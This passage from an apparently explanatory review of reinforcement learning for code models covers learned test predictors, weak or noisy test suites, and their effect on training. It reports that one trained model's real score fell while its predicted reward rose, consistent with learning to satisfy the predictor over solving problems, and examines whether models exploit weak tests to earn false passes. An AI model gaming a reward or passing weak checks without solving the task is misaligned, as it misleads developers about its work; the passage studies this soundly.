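The predictions for Gemini were more than three times too high. For GPT-5, the overall figures nearly match, but only because the model's predictions were too low for its Go tests and too high for its Java tests. The predictions still ranked the six models in the full comparison fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74, so they are more useful for choosing which tests to run first than for replacing the runs.

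The check is also no longer executable in the sense that matters here. It is once again a model's opinion, and a model in training can learn to write tests that look useful to the predictor. Bruches and colleagues did not use their predictor in reinforcement learning, but Plesner and colleagues did something similar for code. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and replaced the test runs with another model's predictions of which tests would pass. They then measured the trained model's score, the average share of tests passed, by running real tests:

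| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Real test runs | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Predictions by a 30-billion-parameter model | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Predictions by a 4-billion-parameter model | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so even the weak predictor helped at first. The real score in the run with that predictor peaked early, then fell while the predicted reward kept rising. This is consistent with the model learning to satisfy the predictor instead of solving the problems, though the researchers did not establish what it had exploited. They trained only once with each predictor, so the exact gap is uncertain.

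### What faulty tests do to training

Real test runs also give wrong rewards if the tests are weak. In *Themis* (AAAI 2026), Ye, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic data set. Because the tests were weak, the rewards soon approached 1, which left almost no difference between attempts for the model to learn from. The training brought no improvement, and the average score on three benchmarks fell slightly, from 57.2 to 56.7.

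Removing problems that were too easy or had too few tests raised the score to 57.7. The averages in the paper's table contradict its text, where this version is still below the untrained model. Adding tests from Themis raised the score to 58.8. In Themis, a language model writes one program to generate test inputs and another to check whether they obey the problem's rules. The expected outputs come from a reference solution. Only the 1.1-point gain from adding tests isolates the effect of better tests, because the filter also removed easy problems.

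The gains were similar in size on TACO, a set of competition problems of which about 40% had five tests or fewer. Themis's tests improved on the original ones by 0.8 to 1.8 points across four models. This range reflects a correction to one average that did not match the scores it summarises.

Random errors in the reward do surprisingly little harm. Plesner and colleagues deliberately reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts with probability *p*. Under GRPO, reversing every result reverses every advantage *A*, so the average advantage becomes:

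$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

When *p* is 20%, the training signal is 60% as strong but still pushes the model in the right direction. Without noise, the trained model's average score was 0.890. The score stayed within 1 percentage point of that at 20% and was about 2 points lower at 30%. Because results varied between runs, the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points. Errors in individual attempts did more harm than errors affecting whole groups. Reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts lowered the best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when the same share of errors affected whole groups.

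*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more general condition, with separate rates for false passes and false fails. Training moves in the right direction as long as the check accepts right programs more often than wrong ones, and a smaller gap between those acceptance rates mainly slows training. The condition resembles the one in the theorem by Wen and colleagues, with right programs in place of correct reasoning. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the optimistic view. It argues that noise can look harmless in experiments if some of the supposedly wrong answers in the training data are right, so it verifies that those answers are wrong before running its own experiments, which include mathematics.

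A real test suite makes the same errors repeatedly. Tests at ages 10 and 30 always accept `age <= 18`, so the same wrong program earns a reward in every round and the error never averages out. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect in an experiment whose main analyses were fixed in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 problems from MBPP, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or about 105 extra tests per problem instead. Zhang ran each version five times and kept everything else the same.

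The weak tests raised the average training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points below the one trained on the stronger tests. A gap of more than 0.75 points was statistically unlikely. Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit, so the stronger suite also failed some programs wrongly.

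The model does not seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. But the experiment was small, and training improved scores on new problems by less than 3 points in either version, so there was little improvement that weak tests could have reduced. A stronger model that trains for longer has more opportunity to find and repeat a wrong program that is rewarded.

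Zhang could also predict which problems would produce false passes. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang counted the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 problems with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. A developer needs stronger tests for this audit but runs them on only a few programs per problem, and can then repair or drop the worst problems without running the larger suite throughout training.
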